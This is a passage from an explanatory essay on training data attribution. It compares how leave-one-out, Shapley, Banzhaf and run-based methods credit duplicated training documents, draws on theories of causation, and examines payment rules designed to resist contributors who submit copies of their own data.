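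The guarantee's usefulness depends on the distance measure. An article that wrongly says 1934 may differ from the press release by a single digit, while an accurate rewrite differs in dozens of words. Swapping the press release for the wrong article can take v from 1 to 0, so if we measure distance by wording, the constant has to be so large that the bound is useless. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that the assumption holds for a family of regularized kernel methods, but this doesn't show whether it holds for a large neural network.

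### Changing the labels instead of deleting the copies

*Integrated Influence* keeps every training example instead of using subsets, but changes the labels to those of a baseline dataset. Ideally, this baseline contains no information about the behaviour, whether unique to one example or shared by several. The method then moves all the labels back to their true values in small steps and adds up each example's influence along the way. Because every copy loses its information at the same time, no copy can make up for the loss of another. The scores sum to the total change between the baseline and the actual model, much as efficiency requires.

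In the ridge example, the prediction at x = 1 is the leverage of a copy, 0.099, times the sum of the copies' labels. If the baseline sets all ten labels to 0, restoring any one label to 1 adds 0.099. This is each copy's Shapley value, and the ten values add up to 0.990. Each copy's leave-one-out effect of 0.0011 could be read as its unique information and the remaining 0.098 as its part of the shared information, although the method gives only one number per example.

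The result depends heavily on the baseline. With baseline labels of 0.5, each copy gets half as much credit. For models with a squared-error loss, *Integrated Influence* shows that the ordinary influence function amounts to a single step from a baseline whose labels equal the model's own predictions. In the ridge example, those baseline labels are 0.990, already almost 1, so each copy's influence score is only 0.00098.

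For neural networks, the paper builds the baseline by training the model for a few epochs to do worse on the test example while still fitting the training data, then using that model's predictions as labels. On 5,000 images of handwritten digits, the method had a Linear Datamodeling Score of 0.164, against 0.138 for the next best method. This result is weak evidence about redundancy because the main experiments didn't include planted duplicates and the score rarely exposes masking.

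### Subsets too small to train a useful model

One objection to averaging over subsets is that nobody would train on most of them. With ten copies of an example, half of each copy's Shapley value comes from subsets with less than 7 per cent of the training data, and 90 per cent comes from subsets with less than 21 per cent. A language model trained on a tiny fraction of its data may write poor sentences and give no dates.

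If so, a copy gets no credit in those subsets, because v is 0 with or without it. Suppose the model can't answer any question until it has a fifth of its data. Each copy's Shapley value then falls from 0.1 to about 0.011, and the ten copies together get 0.107. The other 0.893 goes to the general documents that taught the model to read and write. This split makes sense for someone who wants to know what made the whole behaviour possible, but not for a developer who only wants to divide a payment among the ten sites. That developer can keep the other documents in every subset and treat only the ten articles as players, which restores the shares of 1/10. Meliou and colleagues similarly let users mark database rows as fixed background.

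Small subsets may also be more informative. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, Kwon and Zou found that training noise affects larger subsets more, and they proposed Beta Shapley, which gives smaller subsets more weight. Hammoudeh and Lowd also cite Lin and colleagues (2022), who found that small subsets sometimes expose malicious training examples better. An attacker who inserts the same bad example many times would be hard to catch at a high sampling rate because each copy's effect shrinks with (1 − p)^(k − 1).

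### Credit for a copy that nobody would miss

Defenders of leave-one-out credit object that the Shapley value gives each copy 0.1 of the credit for an effect that would survive its deletion.

Defenders of averaging accept this, but reply that leave-one-out credit also has a hidden assumption. It treats each copy as if it joined the training set last, after the model had already learned the date from the other nine, but only one of the ten can be last. If the copies joined in some order, the model would learn the date from the first, and nothing about the articles determines which copy that is. Averaging over orders gives each copy the same chance of being first.

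The reply supports equal shares as a way to divide a payment. It doesn't make them useful for pruning data, because a ranking by Shapley value would place all ten copies together, possibly above a unique document that the model needs for something else. It also doesn't show that a site should earn more for submitting more copies, which the Shapley value allows. And a real training run has a particular order, so someone who cares about which copies changed the model will see no reason to average over orders.

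### The number of training runs

Computing exact Shapley values could require training a model on all 2ⁿ subsets of n training examples. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that computing Shapley values is #P-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Ghorbani and Zou's approximation adds examples one at a time in random orders, training a model after each addition. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, it usually needs about n orders, or n² training runs, which is a trillion runs for a million documents. A faster version replaces each run with a single gradient step but is usually less accurate.

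Wang and Jia's estimator for the Banzhaf value needs far fewer runs because, like Feldman and Zhang's, it uses each trained model to score every example. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of n, and they prove that no other semivalue allows this kind of reuse. The estimator helps less with redundant examples, because random halves of the data so rarely lack all ten copies that the developer would need thousands of runs to see the model fail a few times.

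Nearest-neighbour classifiers are an exception. In 2019, Jia and colleagues proved that you can compute exact Shapley values for them by sorting the training examples by distance from the test example, without training anything. In the earlier example with five voters and ten copies nearest the test example, each copy had a leave-one-out effect of 0. Its Shapley value is 0.1 if all the other examples vote for something other than 1931, because those examples never push a copy out of the vote and so have a value of 0. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) covers the Banzhaf value for the same kind of classifier.

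These values are exact for the nearest-neighbour classifier, but that classifier is only a stand-in for the network whose behaviour the developer wants to explain. The copies get credit because they resemble the test example, whether or not the network learned anything from them. Other researchers compute Shapley values for the network itself within a single training run, one training step at a time.

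## Credit to the copy that did the work during training

The fifth view credits each copy with the change its own training step made to the model. In the training run that produced the model, one of the ten museum articles came first, when the model hadn't yet learned the date. Averaging over orders instead treats all ten as equally likely to come first.

### Production and dependence

Hall argues that people use the word "cause" for two relations. One is dependence, in which the effect would not have happened without the cause. The other is production, in which the cause helps bring about the effect through a chain of events that connects the two in space and time. When Suzy's rock shatters the bottle just before Billy's arrives, her throw produces the shattering, but the shattering doesn't depend on her throw. Under Halpern and Pearl's definitions, too, only Suzy's throw counts as a cause,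 provided that the causal model has variables for whether each rock hits the bottle.

A defender of dependence can point out that the bottle would have shattered slightly later without Suzy's throw, so her throw affected the timing. Hall answers with an example from the philosopher Steve Yablo. Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with a computer and a propulsion system. If Suzy's rock strays at all, the Smart Rock will shatter the bottle at exactly the time and in exactly the way hers would have. Her rock stays on course, so the Smart Rock never intervenes. Her throw makes no difference to when or how the bottle breaks, but it still broke the bottle.

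The same thing can happen in training. Suppose the software that feeds documents to the model keeps spare copies of the press release and inserts one whenever an article is missing. Deleting the first article would then change no step of training, even though that article moved the weights in the original run.

Hall also relies on a principle he calls Intrinsicness, which holds that whether one event causes another depends on the process connecting them and the laws of nature, not on what else happens nearby. Schaffer's argument from Suzy's unchanged rock relies on a similar idea. In training, the first article's step makes the same change to the weights whether nine copies follow it or none do, so the principle supports crediting the article with that change.

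Preemption can also happen before training starts. If a deduplication tool keeps the first of ten copies it finds, that copy's presence causes the other nine to be discarded. Hall calls this kind of case early preemption, because the cause blocks the backup before the effect occurs. In late preemption, the effect itself makes the backup useless, as when Billy's rock arrives after the bottle has broken. Copies that arrive at different training steps resemble late preemption, because the model still trains on the later ones.

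Schaffer described a third kind, trumping, in which nothing interrupts the backup. In the best-known example, a major and a sergeant both order their soldiers to advance, and the soldiers obey the higher rank. The major's order causes the advance, although the soldiers heard both orders and would have obeyed the sergeant's if it had been the only one. Hall describes Schaffer's cases as covariation without dependence. The soldiers would have retreated if the major had ordered a retreat, but they would still have advanced if he had said nothing.

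Ordinary training adds up the gradients from all the documents in a batch and doesn't rank the documents in this way. A developer could create a case of trumping with a cleaning tool that changes the year in every article to match the museum's own website. If the website and the articles all give 1931 to begin with, the website determines the year the model learns, but the model would still learn 1931 if the website were deleted.

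### Ten copies in ten steps

A model with one weight w shows how far the two kinds of credit can differ. The weight starts at 0 and is also the model's prediction. The target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error, (1 − w)²/2. Ten copies of the example arrive one at a time, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 moves the weight by half the remaining error at each step:

w ← w + 0.5 × (1 − w)

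The first copy raises the prediction from 0 to 0.5, the second raises it to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. The k-th copy contributes (1/2)^k, so the tenth contributes about 0.001. The ten contributions add up to the final prediction of 0.999.

If the model trains without the first copy, its prediction after the other nine is 1 − (1/2)⁹, or 0.998. Removing the copy that contributed 0.5 therefore lowers the final prediction by only 0.001. Removing any other copy has the same effect, because the final prediction depends only on the number of steps.

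Under a random shuffle, each copy is equally likely to land in each of the ten positions, so its average contribution is 0.999/10, or about 0.1. This equals the Shapley value when each copy closes half the remaining gap. In this model, averaging the run-based credit over all orders gives equal shares, so the two views differ only in whether to average.

### Same batch, different steps and repeated passes

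Real training steps usually process a batch of examples together. Copies that share a batch overdetermine the answer if either copy's update alone would have been enough, while copies in different batches are closer to preemption. With a learning rate of 1, the first copy in the one-weight model would bring the prediction to 1, and the other nine would contribute nothing. With a learning rate of 0.5, the preemption is only partial.

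If a developer shuffles a million documents into batches of 1,000, the chance that at least two of the ten copies share a batch is about 4 per cent. Preemption is therefore the more common pattern when the model sees each document once. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) say in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that this is often the case for large language models.

Other models train on the same data many times, so from the second pass on, even the first copy in each pass comes after the other nine. Suppose each step closes only 1 per cent of the remaining gap and training makes 50 passes over the ten copies, always in the same order. The prediction ends at 0.993. The copy in first position contributes 0.104 in total and the copy in last position contributes 0.095, so their contributions are almost equal even though no two copies were ever in the same step.

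The copies also mask each other. Removing one of them from all 50 passes lowers the final prediction by only 0.004, and the effects of removing each of the ten separately add up to about 4 per cent of the effect of removing them all together. In a run like this, asking which copy the model learned from first isn't very useful, because each contributed about a tenth of the learning.

### TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley

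Large networks have far too many weights to follow individually, so methods that read credit from a run usually track the loss on a test example. Pruthi and colleagues introduced one such method, TracIn, in 2020. In its ideal form, a training example earns the following score each time the model trains on it:

learning rate × (gradient of the test loss · gradient of the example's loss)

The dot product is large and positive when a step that lowers the example's own loss also lowers the test loss. The example's total credit is the sum over all the steps that used it.

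Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that the ideal form of TracIn needs a separate gradient for every example in every batch. The practical version therefore computes the gradients of the whole training set at only a few saved checkpoints. They warn that the scores depend heavily on which checkpoints the developer picks.

At any one checkpoint, all ten copies have the same gradient and get the same score, so the scores don't show which came first. In the one-weight model, a checkpoint from before training gives each copy 0.5, for a total of 5, although the loss falls by only 0.5. A checkpoint from after the fifth step gives each copy about 0.0005, for a total of 0.005.

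Wang, Mittal and colleagues propose In-Run Data Shapley, which scores examples while the model trains. It treats each training step as a separate game whose players are the examples in the batch. The value of a subset is the change in test loss that the update would have produced using only those examples. The Shapley value divides the step's actual change in loss among the examples, and an example's total credit is the sum of its shares over all steps. The totals therefore add up to the fall in test loss over the whole run.

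Computing these shares exactly would mean trying every subset of every batch, so the method approximates the change in loss with a Taylor expansion. The first-order term is the same as the ideal TracIn score. The second-order term accounts for interactions between examples. With the signs arranged so that a helpful example scores above zero, an example's credit for one step is

η (g_test · g) − (η²/2) gᵀHG

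where η is the learning rate, g_test is the gradient of the test loss, g is the example's gradient, H is the Hessian of the test loss and G is the sum of the gradients in the batch. The subtracted term is large when other examples in the batch push the model in the same direction.

Suppose all ten copies are in one batch and the learning rate is 0.1. Their updates add up to 1, so the model reaches the target in a single step and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0. The first-order score of each copy is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, so the ten scores total 1, twice the actual fall. The second-order term subtracts (0.1²/2) × 10 = 0.05 from each score, leaving 0.05 per copy and the correct total of 0.5. A copy in a batch without the others would get 0.095.

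Wang, Mittal and colleagues write that an example's value falls if the training set contains many copies of it, because the interaction term spreads the value among them. But that term covers only examples in the same batch. Copies at earlier steps lower a later copy's score by reducing the error left for it to correct. The table shows the scores when the ten copies arrive one at a time, as in the earlier example. The first-order and second-order scores measure the fall in loss.

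| Position of the copy | Rise in the prediction at its step | First-order score | Second-order score | Fall in the final prediction if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Sum over all ten | 0.999 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The second-order scores are exact in this model because its loss is quadratic. They give the first copy 75 per cent of the credit for the fall in the loss, but that copy accounts for only half of the rise in the prediction. Even with the order fixed, the shares depend on whether the developer measures the prediction or the loss.

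The steps in real training are much smaller, so the approximations are better. Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 on the Pile, a large text collection, without its copyrighted parts. First-order estimates of the change in loss at a single step were generally within 10 per cent of the actual change, and second-order estimates within 4 per cent. Computing first-order scores added almost nothing to the training time, and computing second-order scores roughly doubled it. The developer has to choose the test examples before training, or save checkpoints and approximate the scores afterwards.

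Their experiments suggest that the scores pick out relevant and harmful data. They used GPT-4 to write texts that shared only a general topic with a Wikipedia article in the training data. Out of about 320,000 training texts, the second-order score ranked the article 142nd on average, while an influence function ranked it 292nd and a search based on word overlap ranked it below 20,000th. In another experiment, about 16 per cent of the training texts had negative second-order values, and retraining without them took around 25 per cent fewer steps to reach the same test loss. Neither experiment tested how the scores divide credit among planted copies.

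When run-based credit scores each example by its immediate effect, it favours the first of several interchangeable examples but the last of several that work only in combination. In the bridge example, the model needs both the bridge document and a museum article. If the bridge document comes first, it gets no credit at its step, and the next article gets nearly all the credit because it completes the answer. If an article comes first, the bridge document gets the credit instead.

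### Approximate unrolling

Unrolling also follows the actual training run, but it estimates the effect of removing an example. Wang, Song and colleagues define the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, an idea from Hara and colleagues (2019). It is the change in test loss that would result from removing an example from the one step that used it, while keeping every other example in place and continuing to the end of training.

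Measuring this exactly would take a new run for each example. The estimate instead starts with the change the example made to the weights and multiplies it by I − ηH for each later step, where I is the identity matrix and H is now the Hessian of that step's training loss. Each multiplication shrinks the change in directions that the later batch also trains. In an example from Wang, Song and colleagues, the influence of an early document about quantum computing on the final model fades if many similar documents follow it and lasts if few do.

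In the one-weight model, the first copy's push is 0.5, and each of the nine later steps halves it, which leaves 0.001. The tenth copy's push is only 0.001, but no later step shrinks it. Every copy therefore has the same removal effect.

The effects differ if the learning rate changes during training. With a rate of 0.9 at the first step and 0.5 afterwards, removing the first copy lowers the final prediction by 0.0018, while removing any other copy lowers it by 0.0002. Influence functions use only the final model, so they would give all ten copies the same score. But unrolling is a form of leave-one-out, so the copies still mask one another.

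Timing matters in larger models too. Wang, Song and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-410M on 1 per cent of the Pile and estimated each batch's influence on the final model. Influence was high very early in training, stayed low for a long stretch, and rose gradually towards the end. Selecting training data only in the early and late periods, which made up less than half of the run, improved the model about as much as selecting it throughout. Removing one copy of a document could therefore have quite a different effect from removing another, depending on when the model saw each.

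*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, by Bae, Lin and colleagues, introduces SOURCE, a method that depends even less on the details of a particular run. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each. It also averages over the random choice of batches, because the effect of removing an example from a single run "may be noisy and idiosyncratic". It therefore doesn't need the step at which the model trained on an example, and two copies in the same dataset get the same score. Copies can get different scores if they belong to different training stages, such as training on one dataset and then on another.

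When SOURCE treats the whole training run as one segment, it approximately reduces to an influence function. In tests on regression, image classification and text classification, Bae and colleagues found that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining without groups of examples better than existing methods. Its advantage was clearest for models that had not fully converged or had trained in several stages. These results support using SOURCE to estimate the effect of removing examples, but identifying which copy the model learned from is a different goal.

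### Credit that depends on a shuffle

One objection to run-based credit is that the order of the data is arbitrary. In the one-weight example, the news site whose article came first would receive 512 times as much credit as the site whose article came tenth. Nothing about the articles justifies this, and another shuffle could reverse it. Wang, Mittal and colleagues' scores are deterministic only because they are computed for one run's shuffle, and a new run with a different shuffle would produce different scores. This weakens their claim that determinism is an advantage over scores based on retraining, which can vary from run to run.

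Defenders can reply that the scores are supposed to explain one particular model. Suzy may have thrown a split second before Billy by luck, but her rock still broke the bottle. Wang, Mittal and colleagues similarly distinguish retraining-based Shapley values, which measure an example's average contribution to what a training procedure produces, from In-Run Data Shapley, which measures its contribution to the model the developer actually trained and deployed. They recommend the retraining-based version for understanding the learning process in general.

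This reply is convincing as an account of how the deployed model came to give the date. It is a much weaker reason to pay the first site more, because that site came first in the shuffle only by chance. A developer dividing a payment could average the run-based credit over many shuffles, which in the one-weight model gives each site its Shapley value.

Run-based credit is also a poor guide to what to delete. Hall argues that decisions should rest on dependence, and gives the example of a weak player who cares only about his team's victory. The team will certainly win if he stays on the sidelines and will probably lose if he plays. He could help produce a win only by playing, but he should clearly stay out. Similarly, the first article may have produced half of the model's prediction, but a developer deciding whether to delete it needs to know that deleting it would lower the prediction by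 only 0.001.

Hall allows an exception for people who care about what produced the outcome, such as someone who doesn't want to have helped produce a bad event that would have happened anyway. The exception could apply to a developer who promised a news site not to train on its articles. If the site's article changed the weights, the developer broke the promise, even if the other nine copies would have taught the model the same date. The site's complaint would hardly depend on whether its article contributed 0.5 or 0.001 to the prediction.

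*Antipluralism PSA Draft* (2021), a reply to Hall's chapter, argues that causation is production alone and that dependence isn't a causal concept. Hall agrees that production seems more central, but he thinks dependence also counts as causation, partly because explanations and decisions rely on it and partly because it allows absences to be causes. Training has such causes too. If a quality filter removes 50 articles that wrongly date the museum to 1934, the model's answer of 1931 may depend on their absence. But the removed articles never take part in a training step, so a method that assigns credit based on the training run has nothing to score.

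## Rules that pay nothing extra for copies

So far the set of ten museum articles has been fixed, but once credit decides who gets paid, contributors can change what they submit. If each article earns a tenth of a payment, a news site has a reason to submit its article again under another name, and copying a file takes almost no effort. The sixth view therefore requires any rule for sharing out money to be replication-robust, meaning that a contributor can't raise its total by submitting copies of its own data.

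The buyer gains nothing from the extra copies, so the copying site's gain comes out of the other sites' pay. Those sites then have the same reason to copy. If all ten submit ten copies each, every site again gets a tenth of the payment, and the developer has to process a hundred articles when ten would have been enough.

The condition makes most sense for payments. It is less useful to a developer who only wants to know why the model answers 1931, because a site whose article appeared ten times in training may have contributed more to that answer.

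### Two sellers and one copy

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) proposes a market in which, for example, shops sell counts of their passing customers and a logistics company buys help forecasting demand. The company says how much extra accuracy is worth to it. The market trains a model on the shops' data, charges the company for the improvement, and divides the money among the shops.

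Suppose sellers A and B offer identical data. Leave-one-out credit gives each of them nothing, which Agarwal and colleagues call clearly undesirable. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/2 of the credit. If A then offers its data a second time under another name, each of the three names gets 1/3, so A collects 2/3. The model is no more accurate than before, but B's share has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3.

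With m identical sellers, one who submits r copies collects r/(m + r − 1) of the payment. If one of the ten news sites submits its article ten times, there are 19 copies, and that site gets 10/19, or 53 per cent.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that any rule that pays identical data equally and hands out the whole payment can end up paying a seller extra for copies. The proof compares two markets. In one, A and B sell identical data, and A also sells a copy under a false name. In the other, A, B and C are honest sellers who happen to have identical data, so the rule has to pay each of them 1/3. The rule receives the same three datasets in both markets, with no information about who is behind each name, so it has to pay A's false name as much as it pays C. A therefore collects 2/3 in the first market.

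To be robust to copying, a market must withhold part of the payment, pay unequally for identical data, or identify its sellers. If it knows that two of the names belong to A, it can treat A as one seller and pay it 1/2. But A might then ask a friend to register the copy.

### How copies shift the Shapley weights

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, explain why some rules reward copying and others don't. They assume diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning a contributor never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. They also assume that a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains the original or another copy.

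Under the Shapley value, a contributor with several copies gets credit only for the first copy to arrive in the random order. The more copies it has, the earlier the first tends to arrive, when fewer other contributors are present. With diminishing returns, an earlier arrival adds more, so extra copies tend to raise the contributor's total credit.

Han and colleagues work through a game with three contributors. One of them adds 3 when it joins nobody, 2 on average when it joins one of the others, and 1 when it joins both. With no copies, each of these cases has a weight of 1/3 under the Shapley value, so the contributor gets

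3 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 2

If it adds one copy, there are four names. One of its two comes first in half of the orders, so the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and it gets

3 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/6 = 7/3

The weights always sum to 1, but they shift towards the smallest sets as the number of copies grows. The copying contributor's total therefore approaches 3, the value of its data alone.

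The Banzhaf value behaves differently because it weights all subsets equally. A name gets credit only from subsets that contain none of the contributor's other names, and each extra name halves the share of subsets that qualify. With k copies, the contributor has k + 1 names, so their total credit is multiplied by (k + 1)/2^k, which is 1 for one copy, 3/4 for two and 1/2 for three. In the example, the total stays at 2 with one copy and falls to 1.5 with two.

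Leave-one-out credit falls to zero with the first copy.

| Copies added | Shapley total | Banzhaf total | Leave-one-out total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 2.82 | 0.04 | 0 |

Han and colleagues also prove that a semivalue is robust exactly when copying never increases the combined weight on the smallest sets, whatever the size cutoff. They use this condition to construct a "robust Shapley value" that puts less weight on small sets. In the example, this value is 1.5 without copying and 1.33 with one copy, so an honest contributor gets a quarter less than its Shapley value of 2.

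The Banzhaf value resists copying only because it leaves some money unpaid. When A and B hold identical data and A adds a copy under a new name, each of the three names has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so a quarter of the payment is left over. If the market scales the values up to pay out the full amount, each name gets 1/3 and A collects 2/3 again.

### When a copy does add something

The assumption that copies add nothing is close to true in some tests. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, trained classifiers on handwritten digits from ten parties, each with 1,000 images of one digit. Repeating the images of a single digit up to 50 times reduced overall accuracy only slightly.

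Han and colleagues ran similar checks on three classification tasks, one with forest cover data and two with photographs. A contributor's copies added almost nothing once the original was certain to be present. The contributor's share of the payments rose with each copy under the Shapley value, but not under the Banzhaf value or the robust Shapley value. Training noise made leave-one-out credit erratic. The contributors held whole datasets, so the results are weak evidence about single documents.

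A language model might learn a fact a little better from each repetition. Suppose each copy of the museum article closes half of the remaining gap, as in one of the earlier examples, and nine other sites submit one copy each. The tenth site's Banzhaf value is 0.038 if it submits one copy, 0.056 if it submits two and 0.063 if it submits three. Copying raises its credit by up to 69 per cent, although the model was already almost certain of the date. Han and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply because a copy adds something even to a set that contains the original, though returns still diminish. Leave-one-out doesn't reward copying here, since it gives the site the same total credit for two copies as for one, and less for three.

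A contributor could also alter its copies slightly to hide them. Han and colleagues show that the contributor gains little from this if the changes are small. If an altered copy can add at most ε to a set that already contains another of the contributor's versions, k altered copies earn at most (k + 1)ε more than k exact ones.

### Splitting a dataset under several names

A contributor can also use false names without copying anything. Han and colleagues cite work by Ohta and colleagues (2008) on players who divide distinct skills among several identities.

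Suppose the model needs three facts to answer a question. A's document contains two of them and B's contains the third. Under the Shapley value, A and B each get 1/2 of the credit. If A puts its two facts in separate documents under separate names, the model needs all three documents, so each document gets 1/3 and A gets 2/3 in total.

Leave-one-out credit penalizes copying most severely, but it is worse here because it rewards splitting. Removing any necessary document removes the whole answer, so each one scores 1, and splitting a document in two raises A's total from 1 to 2.

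The Banzhaf value gives A 1/2 before the split and 1/4 for each of its two documents afterwards, so A gains nothing. Under this rule, the values of two players always add up to the value they would have as one merged player, a property Lehrer used in 1988 to characterise the Banzhaf value. A player therefore can't gain by splitting in two, but A's split still cuts B's credit from 1/2 to 1/4.

### Paying less for similar data

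Agarwal and colleagues propose cutting the pay of data that resemble other data in the market. Their rule takes each seller's Shapley value and multiplies it by

exp(−λ × the sum of its similarities to all the other datasets)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, sellers A and B with identical data each get 1/(2e), or about 0.18. If A adds a copy of its data, A's total falls to 2/(3e²), or about 0.09.

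A seller who adds c copies collects c + 1 payments, so any such penalty has to divide each payment by at least c + 1 to make copying unprofitable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient, and that λ = ln 2 satisfies it. At that setting, each identical dataset elsewhere in the market halves a seller's pay.

Honest sellers also lose money. At λ = ln 2, A and B get 1/4 each without any copying, and half of the money goes unpaid. If A then adds a copy, A's total falls by a third, to 1/6, and B's pay falls by two thirds, to 1/12. A seller who wants to drive a competitor out of the market might therefore still copy.

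The rule also depends on detecting copies. Suppose A rewrites its article so that the model learns the same thing from the new version, but the similarity measure scores it only 0.3 against the original. A's total rises from 0.25 to 0.36. In this example, disguising the copy pays whenever the measured similarity is below about 0.62. A similarity measure based on wording would miss many paraphrases and most translations, and a language model can produce both cheaply.

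### Charging every name

Ohrimenko and colleagues object that down-weighting cuts the pay of honest parties, so they change the market instead. In their design, every party is both a seller and a buyer. Each pays according to how much better the joint model is than a model trained only on its own data, and the market then divides the payments by Shapley value. A party that adds a false name therefore has to buy the model under that name too.

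They also change the value function. The value of a set S of parties is the accuracy of the model trained on their data, plus the improvement that each member gets from it:

v(S) = accuracy(S) + Σ [accuracy(S) − accuracy(j)]

where the sum runs over the parties j in S.

Suppose A and B each hold half of the data that a model needs, and neither half is useful alone. Each pays 1 for the joint model and gets back half of the pool of 2, so both break even. If A registers under two names, the pool is 3. Each of A's names pays 1 and gets 5/24 of the pool, or 0.625, so A loses 0.75 in total.

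Ohrimenko and colleagues prove that copying never pays if different parties' data complement one another, meaning that a dataset adds at least as much to a larger collection as to a smaller one. This condition is the opposite of Han and colleagues' assumption, and it doesn't fit redundant examples. Ohrimenko and colleagues note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary for their result, so the museum case needs its own calculation.

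Suppose A and B each have an article with the date, and C has nothing about the museum. Only C pays, because A and B could already train a model that gives the date. The pool is 1, and the changed value function gives each party 1/3 of it, even C. If A registers a second copy of its article under a false name, each of the three articles gets 5/24, and A's total rises from 0.33 to 0.42. The false name costs A nothing, because it gains nothing from the joint model. The changed value function fails to prevent this because the data are redundant.

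In the paper's own test, one party had images of the digits 0 and 8 and the other had images of 2 and 8, so their data partly overlapped. Under the changed value function, the honest party's value stayed equal to the combined value of the copying party's names, however many names it added. With plain accuracy as the value function, the copying party gained by adding names.

### Copying someone else's data

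Replication robustness compares what a contributor earns with and without copies of its own data. It doesn't cover the case where a rival copies that data.

Suppose A is the only source of the museum's date, so every rule gives it a credit of 1. The table shows what happens if A submits its article twice, or if B, who has no data about the museum, submits a copy of A's article. The down-weighting rule uses λ = ln 2.

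| Rule | A's total if A copies itself | A's credit if B copies A | B's credit if B copies A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Down-weighting by similarity | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Asymmetric Shapley, with A placed first | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Leave-one-out credit gives A no reason to copy its own data. But it lets B reduce A's credit to zero by publishing one copy, and B has no credit to lose by doing so. The Banzhaf value also lets B reduce A's credit. If B submits two copies, B still collects 1/2 in total, but A's credit falls to 1/4.

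When credit is used to assign blame, the incentive reverses, because an attacker wants a low total. The discount that discourages copying for profit also makes copies of a harmful example harder to find, so a developer who used one of these rules to pay good contributors would need a different rule to find bad ones.

### Putting the originals first

The last row of the table comes from a rule that treats A and B differently. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) considers a market in which creators own the raw data and a packager collects it, processes it and sells the resulting model. The paper shows that if the packager merely duplicates the creators' whole dataset, the ordinary Shapley value gives the packager half the credit. With nine duplicates, the packager would get nine tenths.

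The asymmetric Shapley value puts the data into groups with a fixed order, such as creators first and packagers second. It averages marginal contributions only over orders that keep the groups in this sequence. Within a group, every order counts equally. Each group's total is therefore the value it adds to the groups before it.

Suppose a model trained on the ten original articles gives the date with probability 0.9, and adding the packager's reworded versions raises this to 0.95. The ten sites then share 0.9 equally and the packager gets 0.05. If the packager's versions are duplicates that add nothing, it gets 0. The shares still add up to the whole value, but Agarwal and colleagues' proof doesn't apply because the rule doesn't give equal credit for identical data.

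Zheng and colleagues tested this on a nearest-neighbour classifier. The packager's ordinary Shapley share grew with every duplicate, while under the asymmetric rule the creators kept the full value of their data. They also trained classifiers on altered copies of images, such as rotated digits. Removing the copies with the lowest asymmetric values improved accuracy more than removing those with the lowest scores under the other methods.

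The order protects creators from packagers, but a creator can still take credit from another by registering copies. Inside the creators' group the rule is the ordinary Shapley value, so if A and B both hold the date and A registers its article twice as an original, A gets 2/3 of the credit. Zheng and colleagues also apply the rule to monthly traffic records, ranked by date of arrival. A market that ranked every article separately by publication date would remove the incentive to copy, but the earliest article would then get all the credit for the date, even if another site reported it independently an hour later.

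### Independent witnesses and unknown sources

Ten reporters might each visit a museum, read the plaque and write that the museum opened in 1931. None of them copied another, but robust rules cut their pay as if they had. Agarwal and colleagues' proof shows why this is hard to avoid. C, the honest third seller, offers the same data that A offers under a false name, so a rule based only on the data has to treat them the same way.

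If the value function measures only whether the model answers 1931, it is reasonable to reply that the buyer needed the fact only once, so the tenth report was worth little however honest the reporter was. But ten independent reports are better evidence than one report copied ten times, and a developer who cares whether the model is right has a reason to pay for them. That value function doesn't reflect this difference, so the developer would have to pay for corroboration separately, after checking that the reports were independent.

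Down-weighting by similarity can give independent reports more credit than identical copies, because people who write their own reports use different words. At λ = ln 2, ten identical articles receive a total credit of 0.002, while ten articles with a pairwise similarity of 0.2 receive 0.29. But someone who paraphrases one article nine times is treated the same as nine honest reporters. The rule can distinguish them only if the copying leaves traces, such as a shared spelling mistake.

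Asymmetric Shapley values require knowing which data came first, and a developer who trains on web pages often doesn't know. Dates may be missing or false, and the training set may contain a reprint but not the press release. If the market wrongly ranks B's copy ahead of A's original, B gets 1 and A gets 0, while the ordinary Shapley value would give A 1/2. On average, ranking the two articles helps A only if the market picks the true original more than half the time. When the market can only guess, it can put both articles in the same group, which gives each of them 1/2 and lets B profit from the copy.

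## Where the rules disagree on the same cases

When one article is enough to teach the model the museum's date, the Shapley value and the degree of responsibility both give each of the ten copies 1/10. They give different credit in two harder cases.

In the threshold case, the model learns the date only if it trains on at least three of the ten copies. In the unequal-routes case, document A gives 1931 as the museum's opening year, document B places the opening in the same year as the town bridge's, and document C gives 1931 as the bridge's opening year. The model answers 1931 if it trained on A, or on both B and C. Real models may be worse at combining B and C than this assumes.

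### Three copies out of ten

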